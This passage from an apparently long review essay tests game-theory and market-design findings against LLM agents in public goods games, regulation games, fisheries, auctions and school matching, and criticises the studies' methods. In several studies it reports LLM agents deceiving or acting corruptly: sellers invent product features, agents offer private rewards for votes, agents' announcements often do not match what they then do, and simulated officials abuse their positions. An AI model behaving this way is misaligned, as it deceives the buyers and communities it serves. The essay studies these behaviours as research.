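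The mixed groups allow a fairer comparison, since they could talk whether or not they had a manager. With an elected manager, agents contributed in 99 to 100% of cases. Without one, the rate fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix of five different models that included Qwen, but by only 0.5 points in the mix without it. Enforcement therefore probably helps when a group contains a persistent free-rider, as the older models predict. It isn't always necessary, since four Claude agents kept a lone Qwen agent contributing without a manager.

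Paying an enforcer can also lead agents to compete for the job, as economists have long predicted. When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens per round, agents running on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began privately offering rewards for votes, which they hadn't done when the job was unpaid. Agents running on GPT-4o never offered them.

Leaving punishment to individual agents went badly in a simulated market. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 DeepSeek-V3 agents barter goods over 200 rounds, with the option of taking a partner's goods and delivering nothing. Programs that always cheated joined from round 51. The honest agents' total earnings depended on the rules:

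| Rules | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Talk only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |
| Coded regulator fines and suspends cheats | 318 | 1,288 |

Private punishment produced the worst result of the eight sets of rules in the study. Ng and Shen attribute this to agents leaving the cost of punishing to others. That can't fully explain the result, because a market where nobody punishes should do about as well as one with talk only. The market with private punishment also did much worse in the first 50 rounds, before any of the programmed cheats arrived. The agents may have wasted a lot on punishing one another, or the option to punish may have discouraged trade. Each set of rules had only one run, so the coded regulator's 7% advantage could easily be due to chance.

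### Giving regulators a reason to regulate

Ng and Shen's regulator always enforces the rules because its code says so, but a real regulator may need an incentive. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) presents an evolutionary model with three populations: users, AI developers and regulators. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, gave LLM agents the same roles, with these payoffs:

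- A user earns 4 by adopting safe AI and nothing by staying away. Adopting unsafe AI earns 0.8 in one version and loses 0.4 in another.
- A developer earns 4 if the user adopts. Making the AI safe costs 0.5, and a strict regulator fines an unsafe developer 1.5.
- A regulator also earns 4 if the user adopts. Being strict costs 0.5 in one version and 5 in another. Punishing an unsafe developer costs a further 0.5 but may earn a reward.

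Suppose every user adopts the AI and strictness costs 0.5. Under a strict regulator, a developer earns 3.5 with safe AI and 2.5 with unsafe AI. Under a lenient one, it earns 3.5 with safe AI and 4 with unsafe AI, so it earns more from safe AI only when the regulator is strict. But the regulator gains nothing from being strict with a safe developer, and gains from catching an unsafe one only if the reward exceeds 1.

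Without rewards, then, the model predicts that regulators will be lenient and developers unsafe. A reward of 2 makes strict and lenient regulators equally successful when a third of developers are unsafe. A reward of 5 lowers that share to 11%. No reward can lower it to zero, because regulators would become lenient if there were no unsafe developers to catch.

Users can make strict regulation worthwhile where rewards can't, by adopting AI only under a strict regulator. A lenient regulator then loses the 4 units that adoption brings. If developers are safe, the regulator therefore does better by being strict whenever strictness costs less than 4, even without a reward. The model predicts trust, safe AI and strict regulation when strictness costs 0.5, and a collapse of all three when it costs 5.

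Buscemi and colleagues tested this in April 2025 with GPT-4o and Mistral Large, using one model for all three roles. In single-round games with discerning users, these were the most common outcomes:

| Cost of strictness | Evolutionary model | GPT-4o | Mistral Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Trust, safe AI, strict regulator | Trust, safe AI, strict regulator | No trust, unsafe AI, lenient regulator |
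| 5 | No trust, unsafe AI, lenient regulator | Trust, safe AI, strict regulator | No trust, unsafe AI, lenient regulator |

GPT-4o matched the prediction at the low cost and Mistral matched it at the high cost, but neither changed its usual outcome when the cost rose tenfold. A test at only one cost would have made one of the LLMs appear to follow the theory.

When users couldn't see how strict the regulator was, the evolutionary model mostly predicted that they would adopt unsafe AI under lenient regulators. Users played by GPT-4o usually refused to adopt. Regulators played by GPT-4o did become stricter as the reward for catching unsafe developers grew, which is the direction the theory predicts.

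The results changed again when the agents played ten rounds. GPT-4o agents playing developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, which brought the results closer to the theory's predictions. Mistral's agents mostly trusted and complied over ten rounds, even with discerning users, so their distrust in the single-round game wasn't a stable trait. As in the AI race, the predictions assume that agents copy successful strategies, but these LLM agents never copied anyone.

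### Adding the media

Users can judge a regulator only if someone tells them how it behaves. *Trust or Check?* (2026) treats trust as checking less often and concludes that AI companies can shift growing risks onto users unless checking is easy. In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) add a fourth population of media commentators, who can either investigate AI products, which lowers their payoff, or recommend them without investigating.

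In their main example, a commentator who doesn't investigate is wrong half the time. If every user follows the recommendations, investigating pays when

½ × (reputation gained if right + reputation lost if wrong) > cost of investigating.

Suppose a wrong recommendation lowers reputation by 1 unit. If investigating lowers the payoff by 0.5, any gain from being right makes investigating worthwhile, but if it lowers the payoff by 5, the gain has to exceed 9.

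The model's predictions depend on whom the commentators investigate. If they investigate developers, nobody uses unsafe products, so developers choose safety and regulators don't need to be strict. If they investigate regulators, strict regulation persists as long as it isn't too expensive.

The team ran single-round games with GPT-4o and Mistral Large in March 2025. As predicted, commentators investigated when they stood to gain enough reputation. When they investigated developers, the developers were mostly safe and the regulators lenient, also as predicted. But when they investigated regulators, the regulators were still mostly lenient and the developers were less safe than predicted.

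Balabanova and colleagues count this as a discrepancy, but the cost of being strict may explain some of it. In the one complete prompt they printed, strictness costs 5, more than the 4 a regulator earns from adoption. If the other games used the same cost, a regulator facing safe developers would earn more by being lenient.

The same prompt could also have confused the agents about what they were choosing. It describes the regulator's lenient choice first and the strict one second, then offers "Option A" and "Option B" without saying which is which. According to the payoffs, Option A is the strict choice, and the order is also reversed for developers and users. This wouldn't affect an agent that looked only at payoffs, but a regulator that matched the options to the descriptions by order would choose Option B to be strict, and the experimenters would record its choice as lenient.

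### Penalising sellers when nobody can check the truth

In these games, a strict regulator always catches an unsafe developer. An online marketplace usually can't check whether a jacket is waterproof and has to rely on complaints, some of which are mistaken. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a reputation penalty for this situation. They tested it in July 2026 on LLM sellers running on Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash.

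These sellers wrote their own product listings and often invented features to compete, even when the prompt told them to be honest. Lying paid, because LLM buyers preferred a listing with invented features to an honest one at least 80% of the time. After each round, the platform lowers a seller's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

c × (1 + 3.6r) × (complaint rate − 0.075),

or by nothing if the complaint rate is below 0.075. The constant c sets the overall severity. Honest sellers attract complaints from about 5% of buyers by mistake, so they pay nothing. A seller with 20% complaints loses 0.35c at a reputation of 0.5, and 0.575c at a reputation of 1. Trusted sellers lose more because buyers examine their claims less closely, so each complaint probably reflects more lying.

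A rational seller would work out that lying reduces its future sales. The penalty alone barely changed how much the LLM sellers invented. They noticed their ratings and aimed to sell, but apparently didn't connect their losses with their lies. Explaining the connection in every prompt led many of them to write about correcting themselves, but around half of the features they added were still false.

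Sellers lied less when the harness responded to a fall in their rating by adding a note that asked them to reconsider what might have caused it. The note didn't mention honesty. In the version that kept the lesson in later prompts, the share of added features that were false fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A neutral note at the same moments had no effect. When the lesson wasn't kept in later prompts, sellers went back to lying as soon as their rating recovered.

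Yang and colleagues conclude that the sellers became honest out of self-interest. I doubt this because, in another of their results, sellers who saw the note every round became honest even without a penalty for lying. The text of the note can therefore produce honesty by itself, and the penalty may have mattered mainly by determining when the note appeared. Showing the original note at the same moments to sellers who faced no penalty would help separate the effect of the note from that of the penalty.

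LLM sellers were also poor at exploiting the penalty. The best way to cheat is to lie just enough to keep complaints below the limit, which would mislead about 2% of buyers. Sellers told to do this lied far more, misleading 24 to 35% of buyers and ruining their own reputations. A designer who assumes that sellers cheat optimally would therefore underestimate the harm.

The penalty can still protect buyers even if the seller learns nothing from it, because a low rating sends customers elsewhere. This works as long as the platform doesn't also drive customers away from honest sellers. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the full penalty, but only 89% when the platform stopped forgiving the first 7.5% of complaints.

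## Do governance findings about shared resources hold for language model agents?

People who share a resource such as a fishery or a river decide how much to take, rather than how much to give as in a public goods game, and whatever they take one year leaves less to regrow for the next. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that people who can take as much as they like will ruin such a resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later described communities that avoided this by setting rules together, monitoring one another and punishing violations in proportion to their severity. Rule-based simulations have reproduced parts of both accounts. Results with LLM agents are mixed so far, partly because few studies have changed the agents without also changing something else.

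### A lake that most early models emptied

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al., 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five LLM agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch, then learns what the others took and can talk to them. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, nobody can fish again.

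If all five agents take 10 tons a month, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100 each time, so each agent can catch 120 tons over a year. If each takes 20 tons in the first month, the lake is empty and they catch nothing more. A single agent could also empty the lake by taking 60 tons while the others take 10 each. In January, that is half of what the agent would catch by taking 10 tons a month all year. With five months left, it is more than the 50 tons the agent would catch by continuing to take 10 a month. A selfish agent therefore has a reason to hold back early and take more late, and agents who expect one another to do this have a reason to take more sooner.

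The team tested 15 models on the fishery and on two other scenarios with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o sustained the resource for 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Most of the other models depleted it within a month or two. These models are now badly outdated, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

Piatti and colleagues blame the collapses on the models' failure to work out the long-term effects of their catches. When they added a sentence to each agent's memory about what would happen if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource lasted four months longer on average. They call this "universalization", after the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable catch, so it may have helped because they no longer had to calculate it themselves.

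Reward-learning agents can manage the same lake. In *Kant-Q* (2026), a Q-learning program learned one action for all the agents, and each of them caught the full 120 tons. No agent could free-ride because they all did the same thing. The program therefore guarantees what LLM agents are asked to imagine in universalization, that everyone acts the same way.

Self-interest also doesn't necessarily explain why LLM agents overuse a shared resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) compares groups of LLM agents with a calculation of how self-interested users would behave. At the study's main setting, the LLM agents overdrew a shared energy reserve that self-interested users would have sustained.

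### Laws written by the agents

GovSim's agents could agree on a limit but couldn't enforce it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let them write laws as short Python programs. Software tests each proposed law and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically in every later round. A law can cap catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member.

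Each agent needs 7 tons per round and starves if its catch and savings don't cover this. Rehm ran the game in September 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, Qwen 3.5 Flash and 122B, and Mistral Small 4 and Large 3. The table shows how often a group completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Lake | Sustainable catch at its lowest | Needed by five agents | Without laws | With laws |
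|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Strained | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

Laws the agents made themselves raised survival by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, as Ostrom's work would suggest, but hardly helped under fatal scarcity. Even the gain under abundance is uncertain, because it amounts to nine more successes in 40 runs and is no longer statistically significant after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

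Under fatal scarcity, the lake's 28 tons can feed exactly four agents. If a law expelled one of the five, the other four would gain, so selfish voters should pass it four to one. The LLM agents often proposed expulsions but rarely approved them. Most of the bills that named whom to expel would have removed at least two agents, and even the agents who would have stayed voted for these bills only 18% of the time. Self-interest therefore doesn't explain why the bills failed.

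Agents were much more likely to approve a law when the expulsion it caused was delayed. Rehm tested two versions of one law. The first expelled an agent immediately, and its preview named the victim. The second expelled an agent in a later round, and its preview showed no effect. Approval was 8% for the immediate version and 55% for the delayed one. Leaving the name out of the immediate version's preview raised approval only to 15%, so the delay seems to have mattered more than the name. A payoff-maximising voter might also prefer the delayed law, since the expulsion may never happen, but wouldn't respond to a reminder about duty, as these agents did. Under fatal scarcity, they accepted their own expulsion 34% of the time with no added note, 91% with a note about duty to the community and 2.5% with a note about self-interest.

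Rehm also gave the group a treasury of 100 tons. At worst, the lake falls 7 tons short each round, or 84 tons over the game, so a coded rule that capped catches and paid out the difference should keep all five agents alive every time. The LLM agents had to pass such a law themselves, and only 27.5% of groups avoided starvation. With extended reasoning and no treasury, the same share avoided starvation, but every one of those groups had expelled someone. Expelled agents don't count as starved in this measure, so the equal rates reflect very different outcomes for the groups.

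### One fishery with both kinds of agent

Rehm's study has no rule-based agents to compare with. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, ran a similar fishery with both kinds. In their model, a stock R in a lake with capacity K grows each round by

r × R × (1 − R/K).

Growth peaks at rK/4, when the lake is half full. This is 5% of capacity in the harsh environment, where r = 0.2, and 15% in the rich one, where r = 0.6. Agents have to eat, so a group can die from catching too little as well as too much.

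The rule-based agents copied the strategies of richer peers, voted on a catch limit and could pay to punish anyone who exceeded it. In the harsh environment, groups that started out altruistic survived longest. In the rich environment, mixed groups did best, and selfish groups outlasted altruistic ones, which sometimes starved even though fish were plentiful.

The LLM groups reproduced some of this. In the harsh environment, groups of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 agents lasted longer when they started out altruistic, while groups of smaller models collapsed early however they started. In the rich environment, the smaller models often lasted longer when they started out selfish, as the rules predicted. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds whichever way they started. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to matching both patterns, often reaching the 50-round limit in the rich environment,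 especially from a selfish start. Each condition had only ten runs, so the smaller differences could be chance.

Gupta and colleagues have a good explanation for why mixed LLM groups had no consistent advantage. A mixed rule-based population contains many strategies, and copying spreads the best of them. The LLM agents, by contrast, only read about their peers' results and tended to stick to the attitude in their first prompt.

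The team also showed that rule-based groups collapse faster when punishment stops partway through, but did not repeat this test with LLM agents. When the team removed both the vote and the information about peers, LLM groups lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 across all versions. Among groups that started out selfish, those with only the vote lasted 38 rounds, so a shared rule seems to have helped even when agents couldn't learn from one another.

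### Three kinds of farmer on the Amu Darya

*LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) compares different decision-makers in a model of the Amu Darya, a river in Central Asia. In the model, nine households live along the river, and each decides every year how many fields to irrigate. Water that one household uses doesn't reach those downstream. The river ends in a lake where the households fish, and the fish need enough inflow to reproduce. Every version used the same code to simulate the water, crops and fish for 100 years.

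The coded farmers followed a rule from an earlier model:

If last year's yield was below subsistence, the agent irrigates one more field, or as many as its reserves will pay for if they can't cover that. If the yield was at or above subsistence, the agent divides the water it expects by the water each field needs and irrigates that many fields.

They expected the same inflow as the year before.

The LLM farmers ran on DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and gpt-oss-20b, three open-weight reasoning models from 2025. The prompt assigned the role of a farmer and listed the expected water, the last yield, the subsistence income, and the water and money needed per field. It also included a request for the optimal number of fields and an instruction to be altruistic, balanced or rational, with "rational" meaning "purely self-interested".

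For the third kind of farmer, a game solver calculated a Nash equilibrium between each pair of neighbours. Each farmer's payoff was

f × y + F − (f × c + κ) − τ × (s + s′) × s.

Here f is the number of fields irrigated, y the yield per field, F the income from fishing, c the cost per field and κ the household's living costs. The farmer plans s fields and the neighbour plans s′. The last term taxes farmers for the harm their water use does to others, and τ sets the level of the tax. If τ = 0.25 and the neighbour plans four fields, the farmer pays 8 in tax for planning four fields and 24 for planning eight, so the tax rises faster than water use.

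The table shows the final budgets of the poorest and richest households. Shi and colleagues equate a high tax with altruism and no tax with self-interest, so the solver's results appear in the same columns.

| Who chose the fields | Altruistic (τ = 1) | Balanced (τ = 0.25) | Rational (τ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1,204 to 1,638 | −2,792 to 1,722 | −7,133 to 2,850 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2,250 to 1,782 | −1,438 to 1,572 | −5,250 to 2,494 |
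| QwQ-32B | −970 to 2,193 | −1,504 to 1,953 | −1,215 to 3,250 |
| Game solver | 3,950 to 4,550 | 4,042 to 4,620 | −246 to 3,310 |

The LLM farmers' activities somewhat resembled those of the coded farmers. In both versions, upstream households could keep farming while downstream households could not. But comparing only the activities would have missed a difference in outcomes. The coded farmers kept the community going, although unequally, while some households in the LLM version ended up heavily in debt.

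Poor decisions by the language models may not explain all of the debt. The rule for struggling coded farmers includes a check of their reserves, and the solver's formula limits fields to what the household can afford. Shi and colleagues don't list the household's budget among the items in the LLM farmers' prompt. If the prompt left it out, the LLM farmers had no way to tell how deep in debt they were. Adding the budget to the prompt and barring purchases that a household can't afford would show how much of the debt came from poor decisions.

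The LLM farmers told to be "rational" also fell far short of rational behaviour. With no tax, the solver calculated what self-interested neighbours would do, and its poorest household ended 246 in debt. When DeepSeek-R1 farmers were told to pursue their own gain, their poorest household ended 7,133 in debt, and their richest earned less than the solver's richest. The "rational" instruction didn't always make things worse, since QwQ-32B's poorest household did slightly better with it than with the "balanced" instruction.

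In another version, an LLM first turned the description of the river into a game with two options, high and low water use, and LLM farmers then played it. They never interpreted "low" as planting nothing, and they kept paying to irrigate as their budgets shrank, when a real farmer would probably have stopped.

### A tax that no LLM farmer faced

In the solver's version of the river, a tax of τ = 0.25 let every household both farm and fish, and the poorest ended with 4,042. Shi and colleagues conclude that changing the payoffs works better than using a prompt to change an LLM agent's attitude.

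The experiment doesn't support that comparison, because the game solver chose all the actions in the taxed runs. The solver had to account for the tax, since τ is part of the formula it solves. The LLM farmers were only instructed to be altruistic, balanced or rational. The two sets of runs differ in both the decision-maker and the method used to influence it, and they don't show how an LLM farmer would respond to a tax.

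To test this, a researcher could state the tax in the LLM farmers' prompt, deduct it from their budgets and raise it in steps. The farmers might well use less water. But most models in the collective-risk game contributed nearly the same amount whether the risk was 10% or 90%, so a designer shouldn't assume that LLM farmers would respond to the size of the tax.

In the same study, a central authority that gave every household the same number of fields produced the second-wealthiest community, although farming eventually collapsed because the authority mispredicted the water inflow. This authority was also a coded rule, so we don't know whether an LLM authority would forecast better or share the water equally.

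### A matched game of industry and war

*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* comes closer to changing only the agents. Twenty players, linked in a network, own polluting industry, green industry and weapons. Each turn, every player's activity uses up part of a shared biosphere:

polluting blocks + (weapons − green blocks, if positive).

Players can also attack a neighbour and seize its industry. If the biosphere runs out, everyone loses. Each player starts with 5 polluting blocks, 5 weapons and 10 green blocks, so the group initially uses 100 units of biosphere per turn. At that rate, it would use 4,000 units over the 40-turn game.

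The rule-based and LLM agents played with the same rules, starting blocks and biosphere. Each rule-based agent had ten fixed numbers, seven for production and three for attacks. The team drew these at random and gave every agent in a run the same set. The LLM agents, all running on GPT-5-mini in June 2026, read a description of their situation. Depending on the run, it could include their neighbours' blocks, declarations of planned attacks and records of who had kept their word. It also included the false claim that green industry could restore the biosphere.

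For each LLM condition, the team selected the 1% of rule-based runs that best matched the condition's resource levels and attack rate. These runs clustered around particular levels of aggression, risk-taking and opportunism. Agents with fixed preferences and no language can produce roughly the same totals, so the rule-based model helps explain the overall course of the game. This is weaker evidence than a prediction, because the team searched for the matching rules after seeing the LLM results.

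The rules could not reproduce the large effects of changing the prompt. In the first set of runs, showing agents their neighbours' blocks almost tripled the number of attacks but also raised the share of the biosphere left at the end from 3.5% to 22.6%. In later runs, letting agents announce their plans reduced the share of games in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. A policymaker who fitted rules to the LLM agents' behaviour before announcements were allowed could not have used them to forecast either change.

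Telling agents the true level of the biosphere didn't always protect it. When the prompt reported the level of a plentiful biosphere, agents left 57% of it at the end, compared with 73% otherwise. The paper's abstract describes the opposite effect. Every game with a scarce biosphere ended in collapse, whether or not the agents knew the level.

The agents' announcements were also unreliable. Even without permission to lie, 44% didn't match what the agent did next, and permission raised this to 65%. The team counts every mismatch as a lie, although an agent may have changed its plan because the situation changed. The clearest betrayals, in which an agent promised peace and then attacked, made up at most about 2% of announcements.

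### Corruption under three kinds of government

Rules for a shared resource also depend on the officials who administer them. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, the Concordia study of simulated governments described earlier, tested in March 2026 whether officials played by LLMs abuse their positions. Its communist template concentrates power in a central executive, the federal one divides it between branches, and the socialist one has an elected government with a mixed economy and a formal role for labour organisations. These templates are simplified scenarios and are not meant to model real countries.

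The table shows the share of runs in which the LLM judge found at least one clear failure of integrity. Each figure comes from 8 to 12 runs.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

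The paper concludes that the regime mattered more than the model, except for models that failed almost everywhere. The figures support this for GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Changing the regime moved their failure rates by up to 58 and 70 percentage points, respectively, while the two models differed by at most 48 points under the same regime. The conclusion is much harder to defend across all six models, because the failure rate under the socialist template ranged from 10% with Claude to 100% with three of the Qwen models. Leaving out the models that failed almost everywhere removes the cases in which the choice of model matters most.

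The regime did make some difference to the larger Qwen models on a stricter measure. Qwen3.5-9B officials committed severe corruption in 50% of socialist runs, 80% of communist runs and 100% of federal runs. But these rates are very uncertain because there were so few runs. For example, the 95% confidence interval for Claude's 10% under the socialist template is 0.3% to 44.5%.

The paper suggests that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm the effect of institutions. This is a strange explanation for the Qwen results, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 is far more capable than a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and failed much less often.

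The measure may also exaggerate failure, because a single flagged passage marks a whole run as a failure. The judge read 28,112 passages, or roughly 150 per run if they all came from the main comparison. If it wrongly flagged 1% of passages, independently, nearly 80% of honest runs would count as failures. Templates whose runs produce more text would look worse for the same reason, and the federal template has 28 officials while the socialist one has 23.

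The older research that motivates the Concordia study holds that corruption depends more on incentives and organisation than on bad individuals. A rule-based version could test part of this claim by giving coded officials a fixed gain from a bribe and a chance of getting caught that varies with the regime. The study has no such version, and its templates change the officials' roles, number and economy at once. Its results show that some LLM officials behave very differently under different institutions, but not which feature of those institutions restrains them.

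## Do auctions and matching rules work when the traders are language models?

People who share a fishery have to agree on rules and enforce them. In an auction or a school admissions system, a program applies the rules to everyone's bids or rankings to decide who gets what, so it may matter less whether the participants are people, simple programs or LLM agents.

### Traders that bid at random

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs whenever a bid is at least as high as an ask. Most large stock exchanges work this way. If a buyer values a good at $100 and it costs the seller $30, trading it creates a surplus of $70, which the price divides between them. A market's efficiency is the surplus its traders achieve as a share of the largest possible surplus.

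Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that bid at random. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, recalls that the strategy fitted into one line of code. Sellers asked a random price between their cost and $200, and buyers bid a random price between zero and what the good was worth to them. The programs had no memory and didn't learn or try to maximise anything. Yet a market of 12 such programs was about 99% efficient, almost the same as a market of students with the same costs and values. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that could explain the result.

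Their result suggests the hypothesis that the kind of agent should matter little in markets where the rules of exchange largely determine the outcome. LLM agents can presumably bid more sensibly than a random number generator, so a double auction among them should be efficient too.

Markets of random traders lose efficiency when traders who shouldn't trade take the place of those who should. In Sunder's simplified model, efficiency can drop to about 80%. Gjerstad and Shachat add in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that the prices don't settle, with a standard deviation about five times that of prices among human traders.

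Gjerstad and Shachat also reject the claim that the market itself prevents loss-making bids. No real market could enforce this limit, because its organisers don't know what the good is worth to each buyer. The limit is a small amount of rationality in the trader, and markets of random traders without it are not efficient. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* similarly argues that zero-intelligence traders are more rational than researchers had believed.

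### Double auctions with LLM traders

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated a 1962 experiment by Vernon Smith. The September study used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Eleven buyers valued the good at between $0.75 and $3.25, and eleven sellers had costs over the same range. Supply meets demand at a price of $2.00 with six trades, but each trader knew only its own value or cost.

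Each round had up to 300 turns. On each turn, the software picked a random trader, who could either improve on the best bid or ask or accept an existing offer. The table shows how the market changed from the first round to the fifth. Dispersion is how far prices typically were from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Average price | Dispersion | Trades in round 5 | Efficiency across rounds |
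|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People (1962)* | *$1.80 to $2.03* | *11.8 to 3.5* | *6* | – |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 to $2.13 | 27.6 to 11.7 | 6.2 | 79–91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 to $2.24 | 24.7 to 28.1 | 4.1 | 58–83% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 to $1.82 | 20.1 to 15.6 | 3.5 | 36–67% |

Only GPT-5.4 mini's prices approached $2.00 in roughly the way people's did. It was also the smallest of the three models, but Struski and colleagues warn that they didn't design the study to test the effect of size.

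The models' habit of improving offers one cent at a time caused much of the loss in surplus. Suppose the best bid is $1.25 and the best ask is $2.75. Closing that gap in one-cent steps takes 150 turns, half the round, for a single trade. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually traded when the gap was about 50 cents, but GPT-5.4 mostly waited until it was almost zero, and many rounds ended before that happened.

Zero-intelligence traders don't get stuck like this. A random buyer who values the good at $3.25 bids above $2.00 in 38% of its attempts, so it often makes a generous offer by chance. The double auction needs traders to compromise on price in this way.

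GPT-5.4 might settle sooner if it had information about the risk that the round will end before it trades. The printed rules mention a cap on the number of orders but not its size, so they don't show how close the round is to ending. Adding the number of remaining turns to the prompt would test this. Running zero-intelligence traders in the same market would also help show how much efficiency the rules produce by themselves.

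The models also traded differently as buyers than as sellers. Over 90% of GPT-5.4 mini's improvements to asks were one cent, but nearly 40% of its improvements to bids were larger than 25 cents. Costs and values mirror each other in this market, so the difference must come from the model. This difference may also be why prices stayed above $2.00, so high prices among sellers who set prices repeatedly aren't enough to prove collusion.

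*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (Jia and Yuan, 2024) ran an earlier version of the experiment with ChatGPT-4.0 and concluded that LLMs could not reach equilibrium. Its results look better than that conclusion suggests. Four of the five rounds had exactly six trades, and average prices ranged from $2.02 to $2.20. The reported "coefficient of convergence" seems to be the distance of the average price from $2.00 in cents, so one trade at $1 and another at $3 would count as perfect convergence. That makes it not comparable with Smith's measure of dispersion. Jia and Yuan also gave traders up to three final calls before ending a round, which may have produced deals that GPT-5.4 would have put off.

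### The same traders under five sets of rules

Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the traders and payoffs the same and changed only the rules of exchange. The August study used GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total surplus of 120, and the competitive price is between 65 and 70. The five sets of rules were:

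- **Call market:** everyone submits one sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- **Double auction:** traders arrive once each in random order and can accept an earlier offer, post their own or pass.
- **Posted offers:** each seller names a price, and each buyer picks one seller or passes.
- **Posted bids:** each buyer names a price, and each seller picks one buyer or passes.
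- **Bargaining:** the program pairs buyers with sellers at random, and a pair trades if the buyer's only bid is at least as high as the seller's only ask.

| Rules | Trades | Efficiency | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 2.55 | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Double auction | 2.42 | 71.5% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Posted offers | 1.52 | 66.5% | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
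| Posted bids | 1.41 | 66.2% | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
| Bargaining | 1.91 | 56.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

The rules also changed who gained, and the side that posted prices got less of the surplus. Buyers took 83.7% of it when sellers posted prices and 14.3% when buyers did. Prices were too low when sellers posted them and too high when buyers did. Chupilkin suggests this happened because whoever posted made the offer attractive enough for someone to accept.

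If strong rules make the kind of agent matter less, the models should differ least in the call market, where a program collects the orders and sets one price for all trades. Three of the models scored over 92% there, but Claude scored 63.8%. Gemini was perfect in the call market and by far the worst in the double auction, so testing a model under one set of rules doesn't show how well it trades under another.

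Bargaining results depend much more on the agents. Because pairing is random, the market would average only 84% efficiency even if every pair that could gain from trading did so. Zero-intelligence traders whose asks ranged up to 100 would average about 18%, because each pair gets only one attempt. The LLM agents' 56% is well above that, and Gemini's 81% is close to the maximum. Gode and Sunder's traders could bid repeatedly, so a bad bid mattered little. Their result is therefore a poor guide to rules that allow only one bid.

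### Matching students with schools

Many markets can't use prices, either by law or by custom. Matching mechanisms assign students to schools, or doctors to hospitals, from ranked lists. The best known is *deferred acceptance*. Suppose three schools have one place each:

| Student | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | South | North | West |
| Ben | North | South | West |
| Cleo | North | West | South |

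North ranks Ana first, then Cleo, then Ben. South ranks Ben first, then Ana, then Cleo. Deferred acceptance works like this:

1. Ana applies to South, and Ben and Cleo apply to North. North provisionally keeps Cleo and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to South, which prefers Ben and rejects Ana.
3. Ana applies to North, which prefers Ana and rejects Cleo.
4. Cleo applies to West, which has a free place.

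The result is *stable*, meaning that no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance is also *strategy-proof* for students, so no student can get a better school by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. Ben lost nothing by trying North first, because South had accepted Ana only provisionally.

Under the *Boston* mechanism, acceptances are final, so South would have kept Ana and Ben would have ended up at West. Ben could have got into South by falsely ranking it first, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

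Stability has a price, however. Ana and Ben would both be happier if they swapped schools, and Cleo would still be at West. An outcome is *efficient* for students if no change could help one of them without hurting another, so this one isn't. Two other mechanisms would make the swap:

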